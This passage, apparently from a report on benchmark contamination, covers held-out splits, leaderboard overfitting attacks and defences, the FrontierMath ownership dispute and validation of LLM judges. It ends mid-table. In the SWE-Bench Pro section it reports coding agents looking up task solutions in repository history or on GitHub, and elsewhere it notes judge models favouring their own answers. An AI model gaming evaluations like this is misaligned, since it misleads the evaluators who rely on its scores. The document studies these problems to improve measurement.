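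The standard error is probably too small because the formula counts five scorers' marks on the same answer as separate evidence, although those marks are likely to rise and fall together. A safer limit would come from the results of models that had not seen any of the items. If the public and private scores of 95% of those models differed by less than 0.45, a later model that scores 0.6 higher on the public items deserves attention, and one that scores 0.2 higher doesn't.

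GIM also accounts for a harder private half. It estimates ability using item response theory, which allows for each problem's difficulty, and those difficulties were estimated from models that had seen none of the problems. As long as evaluators keep the original difficulty estimates, a leak will show up as an unexpected advantage on the public half, even if it helps every new model equally. If they re-estimated the difficulties using models that had memorised the public problems, those problems would look easier and some of the inflation would be hidden.

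Few benchmarks have a baseline like this, although collecting one takes little extra work. Benchmark makers have to test their items on existing models anyway, so they only need to save separate results for the public and private items before publishing.

### SWE-Bench Pro's three splits

Random splitting is awkward for software tasks, because many tasks come from the same repository, the collection of files that makes up one software project. If some of a project's tasks were public and others private, developers could learn about the private tasks from the public code around them. Deng, Da and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-Bench Pro*, therefore assigned whole repositories to one of three splits:

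| Split | Tasks | Repositories | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 731 | 11 open-source projects | Tasks and scores are public |
| Held-out | 858 | 12 other open-source projects | Tasks are private, and there are no published scores |
| Commercial | 276 | 18 codebases from startups | Tasks are private, but scores are public |

The data company Scale AI runs SWE-Bench Pro. Deng and colleagues built the benchmark's held-out split to mirror the public one, so that they could later check whether models had overfitted to the public tasks. The held-out split is the best comparison available for that purpose, but the benchmark's official page, Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro*, states that results on that split won't appear on the public leaderboards, so outsiders have to use the commercial split instead.

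Scale Labs reports that in early tests, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 22.7% on the public tasks and 17.8% on the commercial ones, while GPT-5 scored 23.1% and 14.9%. If the tasks were independent, a drop would have to be a little over 5 points to be statistically significant, so Claude's 4.9-point drop would fall just short and GPT-5's 8.2-point drop would be clearly significant.

The tasks are far from independent, though. On some repositories every model solved fewer than 10% of the tasks, and on others certain models solved more than half. The gap between public and private scores therefore depends heavily on which 11 projects were in the public split and which 18 startups sold their code. If success rates had a standard deviation of 15 points across repositories, the standard error of the gap would be 15 × √(1/11 + 1/18), or 5.7 points, and only a drop of at least about 11 points would be significant.

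Scale Labs presents the drop as evidence that private code gives a more realistic measure of how well models generalise. That may be true for someone who wants to use a model on a startup's code. But the drop doesn't show that the public scores were inflated, because the commercial code may be harder, messier or less like the open-source projects that models were trained on.

Differences in how evaluators ran the models can also look like a public–private gap. GPT-5 scored 14.9% on commercial tasks, 27 points below its 41.8% on the later public leaderboard. In the early tests, it scored 23.1% on the same public tasks, so about 19 of the 27 points come from comparing two different set-ups. The later public runs had no cost limit and allowed 250 turns, as Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* notes, while the early ones appear to have stopped after 50.

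The agent program that runs a model also affects its score. For *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research nonprofit, tested OpenAI models on the public tasks with two agent programs. The choice of program changed the score by about 4 points for GPT-5.4 and 25 for GPT-5. CAIS also found agents looking up the solutions in a project's saved history or on GitHub, which hosts the public code, and blocked both routes in its own runs. An agent can't look up a startup's private code on GitHub, so online searches would raise only its public score, creating a gap even if the model's training data included none of the public solutions.

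More recent results avoid the worst of these problems. Morph, a company that sells coding tools, copied Scale's commercial leaderboard in September 2026. Four models had scores from the same agent program on both splits:

| Model | Public | Commercial | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 61.5% | 51.5% | 10.0 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.1% | 43.4% | 15.7 points |
| Muse Spark | 55.0% | 44.7% | 10.3 points |
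| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.9% | 47.1% | 4.8 points |

GPT-5.4 goes from second place to last, and Claude Opus 4.6 goes from last to second. Morph calls this change in ranking the interesting part and advises buyers with private code to go by the commercial scores. But those scores have margins of error of about 6 points either way, so the 3.7-point gap between these two models on the commercial split doesn't establish which is better.

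The difference between their drops is stronger evidence. GPT-5.4 lost almost 11 points more than Claude Opus 4.6, which is between two and three standard errors if the tasks are independent. Something about the public tasks probably favours GPT-5.4. It could be leaked solutions, online searches, or a better fit with the programming languages and styles in those 11 projects. Scores on the 858 held-out tasks would help narrow down the cause, because those tasks also come from open-source projects.

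They would also help to explain how quickly the public scores have risen. OpenAI reports that the best pass rate on the public split went from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and Morph lists a developer-reported score of 89.9% for Claude Opus 5.5. Hanks reports in *SWE-bench Pro* that OpenAI has since audited the public tasks and withdrawn its recommendation of the benchmark. Better models and better agent programs presumably account for much of the rise. If the newest models scored nearly as high on the held-out tasks, memorised solutions could explain little of it, but if they scored 60%, the public leaderboard would be badly misleading. Scale could find out and publish the averages without revealing any tasks.

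### Why the private half saturates too

If no test items leak into training data, a model that can solve 95% of a pool of items will score about 95% on a random half of it, whether or not the other half is public. As models improve, their scores on both halves approach the maximum together. The held-out half can confirm that high public scores are genuine, but it stops separating the best models at about the same point as the public half. This would be enough to explain why Akhtar and colleagues saw no sign that private benchmarks take longer to saturate.

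The best models on MCP-Atlas are already becoming harder to tell apart, even though half of its tasks are private. Bandi and colleagues reported scores of 82.2%, 79.1% and 78.2% for the top three models. On a later leaderboard from Scale Labs, the top three score 88.1%, 87.2% and 85.8%, each with a margin of error of about 2 points. The gap between first and third has shrunk from 4.0 points to 2.3. Unless leaks have distorted the public scores, ranking these models on the 500 private tasks alone would make them even harder to separate, because the margins of error would be larger than with all 1,000 tasks.

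If a leak has let models memorise answers and pushed public scores to 97%, while the same models score between 70% and 80% on private items, the private half will remain useful for months or years, depending on how fast models improve. Keeping items private has then prolonged the benchmark's life, but only by avoiding the effect of the leak. Private scores will still approach the ceiling as models get better.

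Harder items keep a benchmark useful for longer. The strongest set-up on GIM got full marks on only about 39% of the problems, and many of the rest are too hard for any current model. Those problems would keep GIM useful for a while even if all 820 were public, as long as nobody trained on them. Benchmark makers could put all their hardest items in the private part to make it last longer, but it would then be a much poorer check on the public scores.

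## How a held-out set loses its value: repeated use, leaks and ownership

A held-out set can lose its value even if nobody steals it. Developers learn something about the hidden items from every score computed on the set, and with enough scores they can fit a model to it without seeing the questions. Testing can also leak items, and some developers own the tests that other people use to judge them.

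### What each score gives away

Suppose a hidden test has 500 yes-or-no items and its organisers publish exact scores. An entrant submits 500 answers, scores 52.0%, changes the first answer and submits again. If the score rises to 52.2%, the new answer is correct, and if it falls to 51.8%, the old one was. By repeating this for each item, the entrant can work out the whole answer key in 501 submissions.

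Developers of language models rarely do anything so crude. More often they train several versions, score them all and release the one with the highest score. Suppose 20 equally good versions, each with a true accuracy of 80%, take a 300-item test. Under Wang's rule of thumb for paired differences, the highest-scoring version will on average score about 3 points above its true accuracy by luck, even though no item has leaked.

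This inflation grows slowly as long as developers fix all the versions before they see any scores. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, start from a standard result. If a developer scores k fixed models on n items, the chance that at least one score misses the model's true accuracy by more than ε is at most

2k × exp(−2ε²n)

Setting this to 5% and solving for ε gives √(ln(40k) / 2n). On 1,000 items, ε is 4.3 points for one model, 6.4 points for 100 models and 8.0 points for 10,000. Scoring 10,000 models instead of one less than doubles the error, because it grows roughly in proportion to √(log k / n).

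The result no longer holds when later submissions depend on earlier scores. Blum and Hardt show how bad this can get with an attack on a test of yes-or-no items:

1. Submit k lists of random answers.
2. Keep the lists that score at least 50%.
3. For each item, take the answer that most of the kept lists give.
4. Submit the combined list.

On 4,000 items, the average kept list gets about 50.6% right. That tiny advantage is the same on every item, so it adds up when hundreds of lists vote, while their errors mostly cancel. The expected scores are easy to calculate:

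| Random lists submitted | Best single list | Combined list |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 52% | 54% |
| 1,000 | 53% | 61% |
| 4,000 | 53% | 71% |

All of these lists would score about 50% on new items. The error in the last column grows roughly with √(k/n), far faster than √(log k / n), even though only the final submission uses earlier scores. In Blum and Hardt's simulation, the leaderboard used 4,000 of 12,000 hidden labels. The combined list scored well above chance on those 4,000 and close to 50% on the other 8,000.

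Rounding the published scores is a weak defence. The attack still works when each score is off by as much as 1/√n, where n is the number of test items. That is 1.6 points on 4,000 items and 4.5 points on 500, so a 500-item leaderboard that shows only whole percentages is still vulnerable.

Ordinary entrants do much less damage. Blum and Hardt also examined 1,785 real submissions from about 200 teams to a Kaggle contest on predicting photo quality. The top 50 entries did slightly worse on the 3,600 leaderboard items than on the 8,400 items reserved for the final ranking, the opposite of what overfitting would produce. Roelofs and colleagues likewise found little overfitting across Kaggle contests. Blum and Hardt suggest that people who only check whether their latest entry clearly beats their previous best learn very little about the hidden labels.

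### The reusable holdout

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, designed a way to answer many questions about a held-out set while giving away little about it. Their algorithm, Thresholdout, stands between the analyst and the hidden data. The analyst has a second set that she can read freely, which for a benchmark would be the public split. Each time she asks for a model's score, the algorithm does the following:

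1. It computes the score on both the open data and the hidden data.
2. It compares the difference with a threshold, such as 4 points, after adding a little random noise to the threshold.
3. If the difference is below the threshold, it returns the score on the open data.
4. If the difference is above the threshold, it returns the hidden score with some random noise added, and takes one unit from a fixed budget.
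5. When the budget reaches zero, it stops answering.

If a model scores 81% on the open data and 79% on the hidden data, the analyst will probably receive 81%. She could have computed that figure herself, so she learns only that the two scores are close. If the next model scores 90% on the open data and 80% on the hidden data, she might receive 80.6%, and her budget might fall from ten units to nine.

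The noise ensures that changing one hidden item would barely change the probability of any reply. This property, called differential privacy, prevents an analyst from detecting single items and so from fitting her models to them, however cleverly she chooses her questions. Dwork and colleagues prove that the number of questions can grow exponentially with the size of the hidden set, provided that she overfits fewer times than roughly the square of that size.

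They tested the idea on random data. Each of 10,000 open and 10,000 hidden examples had 10,000 random measurements and a label decided by chance, so no rule could be expected to predict more than 50% of the labels. A simulated analyst looked for measurements that seemed to go with the label in both sets, and combined the best 500 into a prediction rule. The rule scored over 63% on an ordinary held-out set, because the analyst had already used that set to choose the measurements. With Thresholdout, the reported accuracy was off by no more than about 4 points, which was the method's threshold. In a second experiment, 20 of the measurements were weakly related to the label, and the analyst still found a good rule using Thresholdout.

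The proof requires far more data than any benchmark has. Its formula requires about 55 million hidden items to keep 100 answers within 5 points of the truth with 95% confidence and a budget of ten. Dwork and colleagues say the proof's settings are not meant for direct use, and they chose looser ones for their experiments. Thresholdout is therefore a sensible precaution on a benchmark of 500 items, but it gives no useful guarantee at that size.

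Thresholdout is also too coarse to rank the best models. If five models score between 94% and 96%, replies that can be off by 4 points can't reliably rank them. It is better suited to checking whether public scores are badly inflated, because it replies from the hidden data when the gap between public and private scores is large.

### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's method is simpler and made for leaderboards. It gives up on scoring every submission accurately and tries only to keep each team's best score accurate:

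1. The organisers choose a step size, such as 1 point.
2. They compute each new submission's score on the hidden items.
3. If it beats the team's published best by more than one step, they publish it, rounded to the nearest step.
4. Otherwise they show the old best score again.

Suppose a team's four submissions score 80.2%, 80.9%, 79.4% and 82.3%. The team sees 80%, 80%, 80% and 82%. It never learns that its second entry did slightly better than its third, the kind of information the voting attack needs. With a 1-point step, the published score can rise only about 100 times, however many entries the team submits.

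The Ladder's worst-case error grows with the cube root of log(k)/n. Blum and Hardt also prove that no method can do better than the square root of log(k)/n, so a better method may exist. Halving the guaranteed error takes about eight times as many items with the cube root, compared with four with the square root.

Choosing the step size in advance is awkward, so Blum and Hardt offer a version that sets it automatically. It publishes a new score when the gain over the best earlier entry exceeds one standard error of the difference between the two, compared item by item. This is a low threshold, since chance alone would exceed it about 15% of the time, but it still held the voting attack to about the score of the luckiest random list. When Blum and Hardt recomputed the Kaggle photo contest's leaderboard with this method, the top ten changed by only a few places, and the changes were not statistically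 significant.

A team can get around the Ladder by opening several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the hidden set must grow in proportion to the number of accounts to keep the same accuracy, so ten accounts require about ten times as many items. A developer gains the same advantage by submitting ten unreleased versions of a model under ten names.

### How hidden items reach developers

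Evaluators can run an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, on their own computers. Testing a commercial model usually means sending every item to the developer's servers, where the developer may log it. Some developers offer accounts under which they don't keep the text, but the evaluator has to trust them.

The developer receives the questions without the answers. Withholding the answers protects a hard test better than an easy one, and it gives little protection to a benchmark close to saturation. If the newest model solves 95% of the items, its answers are a 95% correct answer key, and the developer could train the next model on them.

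Scoring can also leak the answers. Phan and colleagues use OpenAI's o3-mini to mark Humanity's Last Exam, which means showing it the correct answer beside the tested model's response. This is harmless for the public questions, but if they marked private questions the same way on OpenAI's servers, they would send OpenAI the answer key and all its rivals' responses. An evaluator can avoid this by running an open-weight scorer locally.

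Evaluators are nevertheless relying more on hidden material. In version 5 of its composite index, Artificial Analysis (2026) gives 60% of the weight to tests with private items or held-out answers. One of these tests is CritPt v2, a set of 40 hard physics problems. Models' answers go to an official grading server, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, so Artificial Analysis can report scores without handling the solutions. With only 40 questions, however, a score near 50% has a margin of error of about 15 points either way.

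A developer may not need the hidden items if it can produce thousands like them. Kelly and colleagues drew the public fifth of Humanity's First Exam from across the test's categories, so it gives outsiders a fair sample of the rest, but it also gives developers about 109 examples to imitate. If the imitations teach models only the tricks that recur in this test, the private items lose much of their value, and the gap between public and private scores won't reveal it.

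### ARC-AGI's three levels of secrecy

The ARC Prize Foundation deals with these risks by keeping sets with different levels of exposure. ARC-AGI-2, its 2025 test of abstract puzzles, has three evaluation sets of 120 tasks each, which the foundation matched for difficulty:

| Set | Who receives the tasks | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Anyone | Developers' own testing |
| Semi-private | Companies whose models the foundation tests | Verified scores for commercial models |
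| Private | Nobody outside the contest's own computers | Final ranking in the Kaggle contest |

Contest entrants submit their programs, which run without internet access, so the private tasks don't leave the test environment. The foundation calls the middle set semi-private because testing a commercial model exposes its tasks to the model's developer.

The arrangement limits the damage from a leak, since a company that memorised the semi-private tasks would still know nothing about the private ones. But the private set can't be used to test the models most people want to know about, because closed models would have to run on the contest's computers, and companies don't hand over their strongest models for that.

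The first version also lost value through repeated use, even though its tasks were secret. Contests in 2020, 2022, 2023 and 2024 all used the same 100 private tasks, and the foundation estimated that entrants had received about 10,000 scores on them. By Wang's rule, the luckiest of 10,000 programs with a true accuracy of 30% would score about 12 points too high. Real entrants could gain more than they would by luck alone, because they could build on whatever had scored well before.

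### FrontierMath

Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a set of very hard original mathematics problems, in November 2024. The mathematicians who wrote the problems signed confidentiality agreements, and Epoch AI told them not to discuss the problems by email or store them in common online editors. Many people assumed that no AI company could see the problems.

On 20 December, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which it said scored about 25% on FrontierMath. The same day, a new version of the benchmark's paper acknowledged OpenAI's support. Earlier versions hadn't mentioned the company, and some of the contributing mathematicians hadn't known it was involved.

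Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* set out the terms the following month. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned all of them. It had access to the questions and solutions, except for a holdout set of 50 that Epoch AI was still finalising. OpenAI would get the questions for those 50 but not the solutions. Epoch AI could test any company's models and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else.

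Epoch AI also needed permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement. It asked before the November announcement and received permission shortly before o3's launch. The contract did allow Epoch AI to tell the mathematicians that an AI company was paying, but Epoch AI admitted that it had not done so systematically. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI had already called the lack of openness a mistake and said that Epoch AI should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors.

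Besiroglu also said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. Critics asked for a written agreement, though outsiders would have found it hard to check compliance with either kind. More importantly, a promise not to train on the problems doesn't rule out testing on them. A company that holds 250 problems with their solutions can score every version of a model as often as it likes and keep whichever does best. It can also see exact scores and every mistake, so it learns much more than any entrant does from a leaderboard.

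There is no public evidence that OpenAI used the problems this way for o3. Epoch AI's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, thought the score was genuine but said Epoch AI couldn't vouch for it until it had run its own test. The released o3 scored about 10% when Epoch AI tested it in April 2025. That score isn't evidence of a leak either, because the released model was different from the one OpenAI tested in December and had less computing time for each problem.

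A 50-problem holdout is too small to reliably detect anything but large inflation in a model's score. Suppose an OpenAI model scores 25% on the 250 problems with known solutions. The standard error is 2.7 points on those problems and 6.1 points on the holdout, so the standard error of the difference is 6.7 points. For the difference to be statistically significant, the model's score would have to drop by at least 13 points or so on the holdout, to about 12%, or 6 right answers out of 50. For Epoch AI to have an 80% chance of detecting inflation, the model's true accuracy would have to be about 8%, meaning that inflation accounted for two thirds of its score on the other problems.

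Comparing OpenAI's gap with the average gap of other companies' models, which have had no access to the solutions, would reduce the margin to about 9 points, which is still large for a model that scores 25%.

Epoch AI has since published a comparison from the benchmark's hardest level, Tier 4, which OpenAI commissioned later. In January 2026 it reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro had solved 5 of the 28 problems OpenAI had access to and 10 of the 20 that Epoch AI had held back. Inflation from that access would, on its own, have produced the opposite pattern. But the 32-point gap is slightly larger than chance would usually produce, so the held-back problems were probably easier for this model, which could hide a moderate amount of inflation.

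The current version of FrontierMath, from June 2026, has 338 problems after a revision that addressed errors in 42% of them. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* states that reported scores come from the private problems unless it says otherwise, and that OpenAI has exclusive access to a subset of the benchmark. The 326 private problems are hidden from the public and from OpenAI's competitors, but OpenAI can see some of them. Comparing an OpenAI model with a rival therefore requires separate scores for the problems that OpenAI can't see.

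### Humanity's Last Exam and its successors

Humanity's Last Exam had a larger public set, and no sponsor is publicly known to have had access to its private one. The early version, in Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam (Preview)*, had 2,700 public questions and a private set of equal quality and difficulty. The *Nature* version of the paper, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (January 2026), still described a private set for measuring overfitting.

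The official leaderboard has never included scores on the private set. Its makers state in both the early version and the September 2026 update that they don't report them. By that update, the best model had reached 54.8% on the public questions. Because the answers had been public for more than a year and a half, publishing the gap between public and private scores would have been useful to everyone who quoted the test, even if the gap had been zero.

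Meanwhile, in April 2025, the makers removed public questions that were easy to look up. They flagged any question that a model got right with a search tool and wrong without one, and checked each by hand. They replaced some of the removed questions from a backup pool and finalized the public set at 2,500 questions. If they didn't filter the private questions in the same way, a model with web access would now have an advantage on the private half.

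A bigger change came on 17 September 2026 with HLE-Rolling, a version that the makers keep correcting with feedback from outside experts. They also replaced some of its easy questions with harder ones from the held-out set. Their aim was to give researchers something to move to when models reach the limit that faulty questions place on the original. (FutureHouse, a research organisation, judged about 29% of its biology and chemistry answers wrong or misleading, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*.)

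This makes HLE-Rolling last longer, but it uses up the reserve. It also means that scores on the remaining private questions and the new public set can't be compared directly. Suppose a model with no leaked answers scores 60% on both 2,500 public and 500 private questions. The makers replace 100 easy public questions, of which it solves 90, with 100 hard private ones, of which it solves 30. Its public score falls to 57.6%, and its score on the remaining 400 private questions rises to 67.5%. The private score is now almost 10 points higher, so a leak that raised the public score by 10 points would go unnoticed. Choosing the private questions at random would have avoided most of this, though it would have made the new version easier.

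HLE-Diamond cleans up the test further but does not restore its secrecy. It has 1,000 questions, half on reasoning and half on knowledge, and 272 of them include an image, according to Artificial Analysis' *AI Model Evaluations*. Artificial Analysis has replaced the original exam with it in the index and marks it as not private, so developers can train on its questions as easily as on the original ones. At a score of 70%, the margin of error is ±2.8 points, compared with ±1.8 on the original 2,500 questions. The better questions may well be worth that loss of precision.

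### Rules for keeping a held-out set useful

Benchmark makers should give one held-out score for each released model and none for unreleased versions. Developers would then have little to select on, and they could still use the public split for everyday testing. Where a leaderboard has to accept repeated entries, it can follow the Ladder's rule of publishing only clear improvements, which loses little information because the small differences it hides are mostly noise. The limit has to cover everyone who holds the items. Restricting outside entries to FrontierMath would have achieved little while OpenAI could run most of the problems itself.

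They should also log who has received each item, when, and whether the answer was included. The log should cover the companies that host the scorers. If a company's later models do suspiciously well on a set of items, they can check whether the company received those items before it trained the models. They can also use the log to clear an honest developer, which is hard to do from scores alone.

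Anyone who publishes a score should state who owns the items, who can read the questions and solutions, and who paid, even when a developer built the test itself. Kelly and colleagues work at Google, and Humanity's First Exam compares Google's models with those of OpenAI and Anthropic, so one of the competitors holds the roughly 435 hidden prompts. There is no sign that Google has trained on them, but readers should know this before they compare the scores. When the ranking is close, a test that none of the competitors owns is better evidence.

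A benchmark's makers should set aside a random reserve of items before they test any model, and leave it unscored until they have a reason to doubt the ordinary held-out scores. The size of the reserve depends on how small an inflation in those scores they want to detect. If models score around 80% on 1,000 ordinary hidden items, a reserve of about 150 items is enough to detect a 10-point inflation 80% of the time, while detecting a 5-point inflation equally often takes about 1,000. When the makers open the reserve, they should test open-weight models on their own computers first and then run all the commercial models, including old ones, within a few days, because the developer of the first commercial model they test may have the items from then on.

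## Scorer validation studies: tuning automatic scorers on separate data

Keeping a benchmark's items secret does not make its scoring more accurate. Benchmark makers usually score code with unit tests, which sometimes reject correct programs. Free-form answers are harder to score. A contract summary or advice to a patient may have no answer key, and somebody has to read the whole answer.

People can score AI outputs, but it is slow and expensive. In OpenAI's PaperBench test, AI agents try to reproduce the results of 20 machine-learning papers, and their attempts are marked against a total of 8,316 requirements across all the papers. Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) estimate that an expert would need 12 hours to mark one attempt at one paper, at a cost of $1,200, while a language model does it for $66.

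Benchmark makers write instructions for a language model that scores answers, then adjust the instructions until the marks look right. The most convenient answers to use are those they already have from the reported set. Suppose they start with Model A's answers to 300 reported items. The scorer rejects decimals when the key has a fraction, so they add a rule about decimals. After a dozen such repairs, the scorer's marks match theirs on 297 of the 300 answers. But that 1% error rate applies only to the answers used for tuning. Model B often writes percentages, which no rule covers, so it loses 3 points on correct answers. If Model A belongs to the makers, they have given their own model an advantage, perhaps without noticing.

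### A clean tuning procedure

The makers can avoid this by finishing the scorer before they look at any reported answers:

1. Collect answers from several models to items that are outside the reported set but come from the same pool.
2. Have people mark the answers without knowing which model wrote them. Two people should mark each answer and settle any disagreements.
3. Divide the marked answers into two sets. Keep all the answers to an item in the same set.
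4. Try different scorers and prompts on one set, and choose between them by a rule written down in advance.
5. Run the chosen scorer once on the other set, and publish the error rates from that run.
6. Freeze the scorer, including the model version, the prompt and the settings.
7. Score the reported set.

The makers in the earlier example had 500 marked answers to 100 calibration items. They could choose a scorer using the 300 answers to 60 of the items and test it on the 200 answers to the other 40. If the scorer agrees with people on 96% of the first set and 93% of the second, they should publish 93%. If they change the prompt because of that result, the second set becomes tuning data too, and they need new answers for the final test.

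A frozen scorer is eventually replaced, because companies retire old models and better scorers come along. The benchmark's makers then have to rescore every model on the leaderboard, which takes little work if they have saved the answers.

HealthBench, OpenAI's 2025 benchmark of medical conversations, shows why a new scorer needs to be validated before its results are compared with older ones. The benchmark's usual scorer, GPT-4.1, checks each answer against criteria written by physicians. *MeditronFO* (2026) reports a test in which Gemma-4-31B instead scored gpt-oss-120b, a model for which OpenAI had already published scores. Compared with those scores, Gemma's were 6.9 points higher on the full benchmark, 11.6 points higher on the hard part and 6.4 points lower on a part that uses shared "consensus" criteria. Some of this may come from differences between the runs, but no single adjustment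 could convert one scorer's results into the other's. Anyone who compared a new model scored by Gemma with an old one scored by GPT-4.1 could report about 7 points of progress even if the new model were no better.

### FACTS Grounding: seven prompts for each judge

Google's FACTS Grounding comes close to the clean procedure. It tests whether a model's answer is grounded in a document of up to 32,000 tokens supplied with the request. An answer counts as grounded only if the document supports every factual claim in it. The benchmark has 860 public and 859 private examples.

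Jacovi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard*, used three language models as scorers, or judges, and tried seven prompt templates with each. The simplest template asked for one verdict on the whole answer. Another, called JSON after its output format, told the judge to decide whether the document supported each sentence of the answer and to quote the evidence. The researchers compared the verdicts with human labels on 402 answers that were separate from the leaderboard's examples.

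About 85% of those answers were grounded, so a judge that accepted everything would be right 85% of the time. Because this makes plain accuracy a poor guide, the researchers chose prompts by macro-F1, which gives the grounded and ungrounded classes equal weight regardless of how many answers are in each.

The calculation is easiest to follow with real numbers. The published error rates for Gemini 1.5 Pro with the JSON prompt correspond to these counts (they add up to 406, slightly more than the stated 402):

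| | Judge accepted | Judge rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Grounded answers | 326 | 18 |
| Ungrounded answers | 35 | 27 |

The F1 score for a class is twice the number of answers correctly put in that class, divided by that doubled number plus the total number of errors. It is 652 / (652 + 35 + 18) = 0.925 for grounded answers and 54 / (54 + 35 + 18) = 0.505 for ungrounded ones. Macro-F1 is the average of the two, 0.715. A judge that accepted every answer as grounded would get 0.917 for grounded answers and 0 for ungrounded ones, for a macro-F1 of 0.46.

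The false positive rate is the share of ungrounded answers that a judge accepts, and the false negative rate is the share of grounded answers that it rejects. The chosen prompts had these rates:

| Judge | Macro-F1 across the seven prompts | False positive rate of chosen prompt | False negative rate of chosen prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.50 to 0.70 | 45% | 11% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.49 to 0.71 | 56% | 5% |
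| GPT-4o | 0.47 to 0.70 | 32% | 17% |

Tuning clearly helped. Gemini accepted 95% of the ungrounded answers with the simplest prompt. But even with the best prompt it accepted 56%, and the Claude and GPT-4o judges were less accurate overall than a judge that accepted everything. The rates are rough because there were only 62 ungrounded answers, and Gemini's 56% has a margin of error of about 12 points either way.

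A separate filter disqualifies an answer if all three judges agree that it is too vague to address the request. The prompts chosen for it did worse, with a macro-F1 of 0.55 to 0.61 on 450 other labelled answers. The filter still swapped the top two models on the leaderboard, though their scores were too close to rank confidently with or without it.

### Why the best of seven looks better than it is

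The 402 answers that Jacovi and colleagues describe as a held-out test set were separate from the leaderboard, but the researchers used them to pick the winning prompts. The answers therefore no longer provided an independent test of those prompts. The winning score includes some luck, as it does when a developer releases the best-scoring of 20 versions of a model.

With so few ungrounded answers, macro-F1 has a standard error of about 0.03. If seven prompts each had a true macro-F1 of 0.65 and their sampling errors were independent, the highest score would average about 0.69. The makers would then publish a figure about 0.04 too high for a prompt that was no better than the other six.

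The inflation here was probably smaller, because all seven prompts graded the same answers and so shared some of their random error, and most were too weak to be chosen. Gemini's second-best prompt was more than 0.05 behind its best. Claude's top two were only 0.014 apart, and choosing the better of two close prompts inflates the score by about 0.01 on average.

In *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o with a slightly modified version of the JSON prompt on four other sets of labelled summaries. Its macro-F1 was 0.79, 0.77, 0.76 and 0.56. The average, 0.72, is a little higher than the 0.70 it was selected on, so picking the best of seven doesn't seem to have inflated its score much.

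The range is more worrying because a scorer that does well on ordinary answers can be close to useless on difficult ones. The 0.56 came from FaithBench, which uses articles chosen because automatic detectors disagreed on them. Strong models may well produce more answers that are difficult to score.

### How scorer errors hide differences between models

Let t be the share of a model's answers that are truly right, f the scorer's false positive rate and m its false negative rate. The scorer accepts a share 1 − m of the right answers and a share f of the wrong ones. The observed score s is therefore

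s = t(1 − m) + (1 − t)f = f + t(1 − f − m)

If the scorer has the same error rates on two models, f cancels out when one score is subtracted from the other:

observed gap = true gap × (1 − f − m)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) derives the same equation for a single model's score. The multiplier 1 − f − m is called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect scorer and 0 for one that accepts right and wrong answers equally often.

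For the chosen Gemini judge, J is 1 − 0.565 − 0.052 = 0.38. Two models whose answers are grounded 90% and 80% of the time would score 90.9% and 87.1%, so a true 10-point gap shrinks to about 4 points. Scores would range from 56.5% for a model with something invented in every answer to 94.8% for a perfect model.

A smaller gap is harder to distinguish from chance. With 860 items and perfect marking, a true lead of 90% to 85% would be about 3.1 standard errors, treating the scores as separate samples. With the Gemini judge, the lead shrinks to 1.9 points, or 1.3 standard errors, which is not significant. The makers would need more than five times as many items to detect the lead as clearly as with perfect marking.

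A weak scorer can therefore make a benchmark look saturated when it isn't. If the true scores of the top five models ran from 80% to 90% on 860 items, the saturation index of Akhtar and colleagues would be 0.31, which is low. Scoring with the Gemini judge would raise the index to 0.80, above their cut-off of 0.7 for high saturation.

The FACTS Grounding score averages the three judges' scores, and the judges' J values average 0.44. Before the vagueness filter, the nine models' averages ranged from 62.1% to 85.8%. If the judges' error rates on the 402 answers also held on the leaderboard, those averages would correspond to true scores from about 40% to 93%, a range of about 54 points rather than 24.

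Macro-F1 doesn't always select the scorer that preserves the largest gaps. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, favours choosing scorers by J. Claude's second-best prompt by macro-F1 had a J of 0.57, against 0.44 for the chosen prompt. It accepted only 21% of the ungrounded answers but rejected 22% of the far more numerous grounded ones, which lowered its macro-F1. It might have been the better choice for a leaderboard, although with only 62 ungrounded answers, the difference in J could be due to chance.

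### Judges that favour their own answers

The equation for the gap assumes that a scorer makes the same errors on every model. But Jacovi and colleagues found that the judges rated their own answers higher than other models' answers, by 3.23% on average. When a true 10-point lead is measured as about 4 points, a bias of about 3 points can cancel most of it, though the bias would matter little if the lead were measured at full size.

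Using judges from three developers reduces the problem, because only one of the three might favour any given model. The bonus in the average score falls to about one point. It also helps that all nine models on the original leaderboard came from those three developers, so each model had one judge from its own developer.

The bias is hard to measure for a single model. The Claude judge appeared to favour Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the public examples, ranking it first while the Gemini and GPT-4o judges both ranked it fourth. On the private examples, the Claude judge also ranked it fourth.

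### New judges for version 2

By the end of 2025, Google had replaced all three judges. Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) describe version 2 of FACTS Grounding in *The FACTS Leaderboard*. This version has the same examples as version 1 but uses Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 as judges, with a slightly modified prompt. The researchers chose the new judges using 320 newly labelled answers and also tested the old judges on them, which gave the old judges the independent test they had lacked.

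They did badly. The last column of this table follows from the published precision and recall:

| Judge | Macro-F1 on the original 402 answers | Macro-F1 on the 320 new answers | Ungrounded new answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
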